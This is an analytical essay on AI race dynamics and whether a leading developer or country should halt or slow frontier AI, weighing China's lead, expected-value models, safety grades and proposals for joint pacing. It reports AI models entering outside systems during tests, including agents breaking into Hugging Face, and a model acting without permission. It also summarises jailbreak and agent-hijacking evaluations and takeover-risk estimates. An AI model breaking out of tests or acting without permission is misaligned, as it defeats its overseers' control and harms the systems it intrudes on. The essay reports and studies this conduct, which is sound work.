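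There is some evidence that Chinese companies depend on American models. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that they use distillation, training a model to imitate another, to stay "right on our heels" despite having less computing power. However, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese companies also developing their own algorithmic and engineering solutions to the shortage. *America First* adds that American companies have adopted several Chinese techniques. It describes its own case as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones.

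Even if China depends heavily on American advances, its progress would not stop when America's did. Chinese companies could keep learning from the models already on the market, and as they neared the frontier they would have to do more of the research themselves, some of which they have shown they can do. The AI Futures Project's estimate already accounts for this, since taking twelve months to close a gap of about six implies that China would continue at half speed.

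*America First* also describes a scenario in which American companies slow the release of new capabilities but keep making progress internally. That would preserve their lead and give Chinese companies less to copy, but limiting release alone wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

### What lighter rules cost

Much of the argument about losing to China concerns rules far weaker than a halt. Alexander estimated the cost of such rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He considered laws such as California's SB 53, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

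Two nonprofits that do this kind of testing, METR and Apollo Research, have annual budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work, while training GPT-6, then OpenAI's next major model, would likely cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would therefore add at most 0.1% to the training cost. People at AI companies told him that delays and complexity would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He adds another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America starts with ten times China's computing power, a 2% increase in costs would reduce its effective advantage to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02).

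Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens it by three to six days. He compares this with a proposal to sell China advanced American chips, which would cut the advantage to about twofold. On the same scale, that cut would shorten the lead by roughly eight to seventeen months.

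The estimate is a good answer to people who say that any safety rule will lose the race, and it would still be one if the estimate were far too low. If the rules added 20% to training costs, they would set the leader back only one to two months. But the estimate can't show that a leader could halt and stay ahead, because a halt sets the leader back a month for every month it lasts. Alexander says that most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause.

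### When to stop, and for how long

Alexander's 1.9999-year pause would require the leader to know its lead to within an hour. He was exaggerating, and he says that supporters of a surgical pause recommend being very conservative about both its timing and its length. But even rough estimates of the lead range from four months, the AI Futures Project's lower figure, to twelve, Amodei's upper one. A country that plans for a four-month lead when it has twelve months wastes most of the time it could have used, and one that plans for twelve when it has four gets overtaken. The AI Futures Project would adjust the rules as evidence arrived, loosening them if China accelerated, but that helps only if the United States can see how advanced China's unreleased models are.

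Theft could also eliminate a lead overnight. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal the models or copy the methods behind them. He sees this as a reason to slow down, because companies could use the time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project agrees that the United States might end up further ahead if it slowed down while rushing to secure its laboratories. That depends on the security work succeeding, and nobody yet knows how to keep out the most capable state hackers.

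Deciding when to slow down is even harder. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI risks with the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are advanced enough to learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But researchers would learn even more from later models, which could also do some of the safety research, and that is a reason to delay a pause further.

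The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether pacing should start now. They also warn that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached this level, it may already have passed more dangerous levels. When the extra time comes also depends on the rule. Fixed quotas gain most of it while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is least useful, whereas the age limit slows progress more at higher levels of capability.

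A leader that slows down early to be safe uses up lead time it could have used when models are more dangerous, and it may enter the most dangerous stage with a rival close behind. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* describes a tight race through an intelligence explosion as the greatest risk, since each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that progress in countries that haven't paused limits how long the others can pause, and that political pressure makes it hard to restart gradually as that limit approaches.

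Parrack's figures suggest that America could regain its lead after slowing down. At 1.9 times China's pace, it would gain nine-tenths of a month on China every month, and could rebuild a twelve-month lead in a little over thirteen months. But American companies have had far more computing power for years without getting that far ahead, presumably because Chinese companies copy so much of what they do. To regain a lead, American companies would have to keep their work secret and then work at full speed for a year, with models more dangerous than the ones they had stopped to study.

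## The view that it makes little difference who builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think it hardly matters who sets off an intelligence explosion. People who want the leading developer to stay ahead, whether or not it slows down first, assume that it does matter. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, including its makers. If they are right, a leader that stops loses nothing by letting a rival go first, and everyone lives until the rival builds one.

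### If nobody can align a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI much cleverer than people pursue its developers' aims. They also think developers can't learn by trial and error, because nobody would get another chance after the first serious mistake. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, compares AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. The operators had safety manuals, though they ignored them, and scientists understood how the reactor worked, whereas AI developers have nothing similar. On this view, developers' good intentions don't help either, because an AI doesn't simply pick up the preferences of the people closest to it.

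Applied to a one-sided halt, the argument runs:

1. No developer will know how to align a superintelligence by the time it can build one.
2. A misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.
3. So the outcome is the same whoever builds it, and a halt that lets a rival go first costs nothing.
4. It is better for this to happen later than sooner.
5. So a lone halt is worthwhile if it causes any delay at all.

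Although the conclusion follows from their argument, Yudkowsky and Soares instead call for a worldwide ban, enforced by military action if necessary, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which outlines four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, does leave room for a pause in the United States alone. The United States could use that pause as leverage for a global one, provided it was confident that other countries' AI was not yet a threat. MIRI also thinks that winning the race would do the United States no lasting good, because the models would "immediately or eventually end up with the power".

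Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the odds matter. They write that if a superintelligence had a 95% chance of making its builder rich and powerful and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some government might be reckless enough to try building one. They think the real odds are far worse. A Lawfare review of their book objects that they haven't settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what would happen before the first superhuman system. If alignment is difficult but possible, a careful developer might manage it where a careless one would fail.

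The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks care and time make an enormous difference. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations with different levels of political will for safety. In the best, countries cooperate and spend about ten years on a slow, controlled transition. In the middle one, the leading company has two to nine months of lead time to spend on safety. In a worse one, a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power. His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% in the best situation to 75% in the worst. These are one person's judgements, but someone who accepts them can't also say that it makes no difference who builds the system. However, his situations differ in effort and lead time, and a careful company with no lead might not be able to take many of the precautions it wants to.

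### An obedient AI in the wrong hands

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, makes the most detailed recent case that it does matter who leads. It describes harms that could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how much they could do. Powerful AI could do that work instead. The Chinese government already uses facial recognition and other automated surveillance against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and better models would make this surveillance cheaper and more pervasive.

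The other worry is military power. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for how people use AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has adopted them faster across its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese systems have spread through much of the world. No AI escapes human control in either scenario, so they differ mostly in who has power.

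The paper does make one argument about safety, which is that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate them. But this supports a long lead, and Anthropic's proposals for getting one are mostly to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in those policies, because they would hold back its competitors.

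On this view, how much a developer would lose by halting alone depends on whether the first to arrive keeps its lead permanently. Anthropic rejects the idea that the race has a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If so, a leader that lost six months might lose six months of influence and later regain it. But an intelligence explosion could give whoever started it a permanent lead.

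Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that no government will be able to use a superintelligence, because no government will control it. That is a good answer about superintelligence, but a government could do great harm with the weaker systems that come before it. Those systems might be controllable enough to run a police state and still be unsafe to develop much further. So even if every superintelligence would be fatal, letting an authoritarian government take the lead could make the remaining years worse for many people.

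Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. He suggests this may be because they doubt that permanent authoritarian rule could be nearly as bad as extinction, doubt that anyone will control a superintelligence, or are wary of saying anything that encourages a race with China. He isn't persuaded that any of these reasons justifies setting the problem aside.

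Alexander plays down the difference between rulers for another reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he argues that nobody could revolt against someone who controlled a technological singularity (a transformation of the kind an intelligence explosion might cause), so such a ruler would have no reason to put people in camps. There would also be so much wealth that most of today's political disputes would become pointless. This is reassuring about rulers who are cruel only to stay in power, but less so about fanatics or a ruler who has gained the means of repression and still has enemies to fear.

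### Weighing the two harms

A rival's success could do harm in two ways. People might lose control of the AI, in which case who built it matters only because some developers may be more careful than others. Or the AI might obey, and the harm would depend on what its controllers wanted. A one-sided halt can reduce the risk of losing control while increasing the risk that someone uses an obedient AI to do harm.

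Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of building superintelligence first, and a 40% chance of losing control of it if it does. It could halt for a while to work on safety and then resume. This would cut its own risk of losing control to 30%, but raise the chance that the rival gets there first from 10% to 40%. The rival's risk is 50%. Let a future in which the leader keeps control be worth 1, a future in which anyone loses control be worth 0, and a future in which the rival keeps control be worth *v*. The expected values are:

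*Without a halt: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5v = 0.54 + 0.05v*

*With a halt: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5v = 0.42 + 0.20v*

The halt is worthwhile only if *v* is above 0.8, meaning that a future under the rival is less than a fifth worse than one under the leader. The halt lowers the total chance of losing control from 41% to 38%, but it raises the chance of living under the rival from 5% to 20%. Someone who fears the rival's government might put *v* at 0.5 and reject the halt, and someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would make *v* negative.

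The answer changes as the rival's risk approaches the leader's:

| Rival's risk of losing control | The halt pays if *v* is above |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.57 |

If the rival's risk is 40%, the same as the leader's would have been without a halt, people can consider rule by the rival a good deal worse than rule by the leader and still favour the halt. The rival might also learn from the leader's safety research. If that research cut the rival's risk from 50% to 40%, but only when the leader halted, the threshold would be 0.63.

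Even if developers are equally dangerous, however, it matters who builds it unless they are almost certain to fail. Suppose the risk is 5% for both developers, and the halt doesn't lower it. The halt then only makes it more likely that the rival will be in charge, and if *v* is 0.5, the expected loss is about 14% of the value of a good future. If the risk is 99% for both, the loss from the same halt is at most 0.3% of that value, even if *v* is zero, because there is almost no chance that anyone will be in charge.

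When the risk is this high, a little safety work also greatly improves the leader's odds. If the halt cut the leader's risk of losing control from 99% to 98%, it would double the chance of keeping control, from 1% to 2%. The halt would then be the better choice even if a future under the rival were worth nothing.

The claim that delay is pure gain is still a slight exaggeration unless failure is certain. Suppose the leader stops for good, the risk is 99% for both developers, and the rival builds superintelligence a year later than the leader would have. Everyone gains a year, but someone who sees no value in a future under the rival also loses 0.9% of a good future. If a good future means 50 extra years of life per person, that loss is less than six months, which is smaller than the year gained, but if it means a thousand extra years, the loss is nine years.

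With the original figures, a halt is much less favourable if the leader never resumes, because the rival is then certain to be first. The halt is worth 0.5*v*, so it is worthwhile only if *v* is above 1.2. Before counting the value of the delay itself, the leader would have to think the rival's rule better than its own.

Carlsmith gives a similar example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence and 60% if its competitor does. If the competitor is going to rush ahead anyway, the first country has reason to rush too, both to lower the risk of extinction and to get a better world order if people survive. He notes that the argument is harder for a country that thinks it is the less careful of the two, since it has to weigh the extra danger against its preference for being in charge.

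### How much safer are the careful developers?

Nobody has measured the chance that a particular company would lose control of a superintelligence, but outsiders can compare how companies behave now. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the overall grades and the grades in the two areas most relevant to losing control.

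| Developer | Country | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

The companies differ a lot in how well they test their models and how much they disclose, but less in whether they have a credible plan for controlling systems far more capable than today's. The panel found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". These findings are close to what Yudkowsky and Soares would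 predict, though a poor plan is compatible with a wide range of risks. Companies graded D+ and F might pose risks of 40% and 50%, or of 98% and 99%.

The grades make the worse-hands objection look weaker against a halt by one company than against a halt by one country. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI took its place, the new leader would have the same grade for existential safety and answer to the same government, so *v* would presumably be close to 1. With the other figures in the example unchanged, such a halt would be worthwhile. It might not be if xAI took the lead instead, because the panel found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. A national halt would leave Chinese companies in the lead, so both the extra risk and the different government would count against it.

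The grades don't closely follow nationality, though. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both scored higher overall than xAI, and the three failing companies are each from a different region. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem.

The index is seriously limited as a measure of danger because it relies mostly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. The institute also sent the companies a survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return it. The institute campaigns for restraint, and the panel wants companies to restore unconditional promises to pause, so neither is neutral about halts.

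All five companies in the index that have published safety frameworks are American. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published one. Anthropic's *2028* paper says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Chinese companies must follow national rules, which account for much of the credit the panel gave them. But the panel thought that leaving everything to the government amounted to "complete passivity" about the gravest risks.

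A published framework offers little protection if the company can ignore it. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI hasn't said who has the authority to act when a model crosses one of its thresholds. According to the panel, Google DeepMind and Meta have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in weakening or dropping promises to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have anything durable to replace it. If competition leads the most careful companies to lower their standards, those standards move closer to their rivals'.

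China may also be less likely than the United States to lose control of an AI. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a ruling party preoccupied with keeping power would treat a rogue AI as a threat to its rule and move quickly to stop it, while American officials might intervene only after a public outcry. But the post also cites Chernobyl and raises the concern that officials in an authoritarian system might hide problems to avoid being labelled troublemakers. An employee who warned the public could expect punishment, so a warning would have to travel up through the party, and the government might be slow to learn of a rogue AI.

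One reader of the post questioned the assumption that American control would be much better. If the United States built the AI first, the reader wrote, it would belong to whoever held power then, and even an elected leader might use it to stay in power. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused to allow unrestricted use of its model and then lost a Pentagon contract. Although the company was able to refuse, the case shows that an American government made such a demand. The value of 1 assigned to the leader in the example is therefore high, and a lower value would make a halt easier to justify.

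### Government tests of Chinese models

Governments have also compared the models directly, and most of this work comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. In 2025 it tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 model with a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible than leading American ones to agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions.

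By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. The model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, and did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. But it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Chinese developers evidently differ from one another too, and at least one has made some progress.

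CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so this part of the test compares ability rather than caution.

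These evaluations are good evidence that Chinese models have been easier to misuse, but not much evidence about whether Chinese developers are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence. A model that helps criminals may be doing just what its user asks, and one that refuses every harmful request could still have aims of its own. The tests are mainly evidence about the second kind of harm, bad use by whoever controls the system. Anyone with suitable hardware can control an open-weight model, and CAISI points out that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. This may matter less at the frontier than it has so far, because Anthropic says Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves.

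### The break-ins of 2026

Incidents in 2026 give more direct evidence about control. During tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside systems. These developers took the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's index, but their better procedures did not keep their models inside the tests. Because all four had the same kind of failure, the incidents support the view that the methods they share matter more than their differences. They don't show that every developer is equally dangerous. The companies with the most capable models are the most likely to have such accidents, run more of the tests in which accidents can happen, and may be more likely to admit to them.

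For the same reason, a lack of similar reports from China would not mean much. Chinese models are less capable of this kind of attack, and Chinese companies disclose less. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's panel mentions an incident in which an Alibaba Cloud model acted without permission, and credits the company with dealing with it properly.

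## The view that a halt must be joint

People who hold the fourth main view are willing to stop, but only if their rivals verifiably stop too. They can also believe that halting alone would give the lead to somebody worse. Kaplan said it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, but he also signed the employees' letter asking for a way to slow the whole field. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among American AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

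### Why each side waits for the other

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, so both compete and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether AI development fits that description depends on what winning would be worth. Suppose two countries can each stop or race, and one of them values the outcomes like this:

| Its choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
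|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Race, confident of controlling the AI | 4 | 1 |
| Race, afraid of losing control | 2 | 1 |

A confident country races whatever its rival does, because racing gets it 4 rather than 3 if the rival stops and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because the country would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. A country that fears losing control would rather stop if its rival does, which makes its situation an assurance game. With these payoffs, it should stop if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop.

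Inspection can make a joint halt work even between confident countries. Suppose that when inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country resumes and both race again, which is worth 1. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* on average. That is less than the 3 for complying when *d* is above a third, so inspectors could miss most cheating and still deter it. The more a government expects to gain from an intelligence explosion, the more cheating inspectors have to catch. If secretly getting ahead were worth 10 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than three-quarters of it.

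Matching pledges don't produce a halt by themselves. If each country promises to stop when the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their promises. Somebody still has to propose a date and a way for each side to check that the other has stopped.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* was a request to start building those tools. The letter had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July 2026, including Amodei, Kaplan and another Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, and more people signed later. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic also said in mid-2026 that the world should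 have the option to pause.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the open letter's signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, rather than an immediate pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter was cleverly drafted because it separated preparing to intervene from intervening now, used "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and didn't spell out the full danger. He would have gone somewhat further, but thought the letter said about as much as it could while still attracting those signatures.

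That breadth makes the letter weaker than a conditional pledge. No signatory promised to slow down once the tools existed or said what would make a slowdown necessary.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two new reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

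His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

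Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other developers. The evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they would let outsiders check a later promise to slow down. Slowing down is the next step, and it has to be joint even within the United States, where competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for this step.

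China is the hardest part of the plan. According to a summary by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), Amodei warned that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States sharply limited its own AI in the belief that China would do the same, and China didn't. He therefore wanted strict verification, and he wanted any global slowdown, at least in the near term, to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington in the essay to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and that the Chinese government's response was hostile.

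Americans can see keeping the lead as insurance against cheating, since the United States would resume development ahead of China if the deal collapsed. To China, the same terms look like an offer to stay in second place permanently, under inspection, while the export controls continue. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. States sometimes accept unequal limits. Japan agreed to a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, though it later gave notice and withdrew.

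Amodei's language may also make a joint halt harder to negotiate. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser complained that Amodei was inviting China to negotiate while calling it a "grave danger". The letter cites research finding that people who hear an adversary described negatively become less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. That research concerned the public, not the leaders who would negotiate, but leaders in a democracy would need public support for a treaty.

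Other companies responded much faster than governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, though not a halt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, agreed with Amodei's assessment.

The next day President Trump opposed slowing down, arguing that America was ahead of China and that whoever won AI would win overall. His government has since taken at least one small step towards cooperation, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

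### What Amodei said in December

In November Amodei still opposed any pause. By 7 December he ruled out only a pause without China, according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Express Tribune. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes his condition as a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

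The two statements conflict less than they appear to. One of his November reasons against pausing was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which no longer applies if China also stops. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, apply equally to a joint pause. In December he seems to have thought that a good enough agreement might justify a pause despite these reasons.

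Amodei doesn't expect a joint halt, or at least not one that lasts. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that he questioned whether an agreement to halt could last, and preferred a wider set of measures to slow AI around the world, including national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation. Some of these measures extend the slowdown to other countries without their agreement, as export controls do with China.

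### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about an agreement and has described one in far more detail. Its *AI 2040*, the July 2026 announcement of Plan A, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the 2029 agreement between the United States and China. The agreement ends with the pause from 2035 to 2040. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, calls a joint system of regulation the "linchpin" in *Introducing Plan A*.

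The deal halts AI development in the strict sense only in its last five years. Before then, the two countries slow AI development without stopping it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work. The deal bans a runaway intelligence explosion, so a country can join without giving up most of the economic benefits of AI. That ought to make it easier to sign than a complete stop.

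The main argument for a joint deal is that the United States could not gain enough time by acting alone. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about a year alone, whereas Plan A delays superintelligence by ten. If one extra year were enough to make superintelligence safe, China's agreement would be much less necessary.

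*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a stricter treaty, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Its drafters acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, that verification might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but they think racing is worse. Plan A has some of the same drawbacks, but *A short summary of AI 2040* emphasises that the plan would let research on aligning and controlling AI continue.

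In Plan A, the international agreement comes before any serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project has since suggested that the opposite order may be better in practice, with American rules first and then an attempt to extend them abroad. Lifland's immediate pause is a stronger version of this, meant partly to show China that the United States is serious. However, it would shrink the American lead. If China needs a year to close a gap of about six months, pausing during four months of talks would use up roughly two months of that lead.

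### How a joint halt would end

Countries will hesitate to join a halt if they can't see how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with criteria for deciding that the treaty had met its goal and dissolving it. Their exit provisions mostly cover how a state can leave early.

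His example is an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Such a cap would slow progress without stopping it. The signatories would raise it in stages as they met agreed conditions. Those conditions would be hard to choose because governments might join for different reasons. One may fear human extinction, another engineered pandemics or mass unemployment. They could all support the same cap but disagree about when it had served its purpose.

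The obvious conditions for ending a joint halt all have faults. If the agreement expires on a fixed date, everyone can tell when it is over, but companies can spend the final months preparing to race. The signatories could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents. However, a good record with limited models is weak evidence that stronger ones are safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments might not accept its verdict.

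Finke recommends leaving the conditions for lifting the cap open at first. The cap would last five years while a new international organisation worked out what counts as safe enough to continue. The conditions would have to cover AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories still couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. This is a weak point, because a government that wanted to resume could refuse every proposal, then refuse the extension.

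A signatory could also leave early, with four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre for those chips. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could resume by the time the outsider was ready to train. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

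Under the clause, each signatory stays halted only while the other signatories, and anyone else capable of replacing them, also hold back. Public notice also makes leaving less tempting, since the other signatories would learn of a departure four months ahead and could prepare to resume at the same time.

### Objections that miss the conditional position

Much of the criticism of halts assumes that one party stops while others continue. Senator Rounds and Decker both made this assumption when they warned that competitors would gain ground during a pause. Competitors can't gain ground in the same way under a conditional pledge, because the country or company that made the pledge stops only if its competitors stop too.

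| Position | While rivals have not agreed | If they never agree |
|---|---|---|
| Lone halt | Stopped | Stays stopped |
| Pause as an opening move (Irving, Lifland) | Stopped | Resumes |
| Conditional pledge | Continues | Continues |

The usual objection applies to the opening move only for a limited time, and to the conditional pledge only once the others claim to have stopped. After that, the danger is that one of them is lying or that someone outside the agreement catches up. In 2023 Matheny doubted that countries could reach a verifiable agreement, and Amodei doubts that one would last. Both doubts are therefore better objections to a joint halt than Rounds's. A critic can also argue that even a universal halt would be a mistake because it would delay cures and economic growth.

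Campaigners have caused some of the confusion themselves. PauseAI (2024), a group that campaigns for a halt, says that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should implement this measure right now". It then says that the pause has to be global, because nobody can expect countries or companies to risk their competitive advantage for long unless others pause too. A critic who quotes only the demand for immediate action will think PauseAI wants a lone halt, when it largely accepts the objection to one.

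Supporters of a halt can use the same distinction to answer the charge that they would surrender to China, since the halt would be conditional. That is a good answer, but it can obscure their admission that nothing will stop until China agrees.

### Does a conditional pledge cost anything?

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied to Amodei's September essay that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought their models were dangerous, they were free to slow down on their own. He added that giving up some performance for greater reliability was good business anyway.

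The suspicion behind this is reasonable. A company that promises to stop if China stops can train whatever it likes until then. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that China will stop, it expects to give up only a twentieth of what it would give up by halting unconditionally. A company that never intended to stop could make the same promise.

A joint slowdown might suit the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Amodei himself described coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows equally, the leader keeps the best product. The leader's support for a joint slowdown is therefore poor evidence that it is sacrificing anything, though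 this doesn't make the policy wrong.

The usual answer to Sacks is that a developer who is free to slow down alone may achieve nothing by doing so. Someone can vote for higher taxes without sending the government a voluntary donation and not be a hypocrite, because one donation won't pay for a railway. Similarly, a developer can consistently support a joint halt and refuse to go first if the benefit comes only when everyone takes part.

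That is a good answer for a long halt but a poor one for short delays. Anthropic adopted a six-week postponement and a 14-day wait without any agreement. This shows that the company is willing to do some of what Sacks asked and that he was right that it could, so neither Anthropic nor its rivals can cite competition as a reason to refuse every delay.

Companies can also make the condition easier to meet by spending money and giving up secrecy. Anthropic now lets outside evaluators watch its research, which a company counting on verification to fail would have little reason to do. The evaluators can't verify anything in China, but they give other American companies a way to check whether Anthropic is keeping an agreement, and they test a method that a treaty might use.

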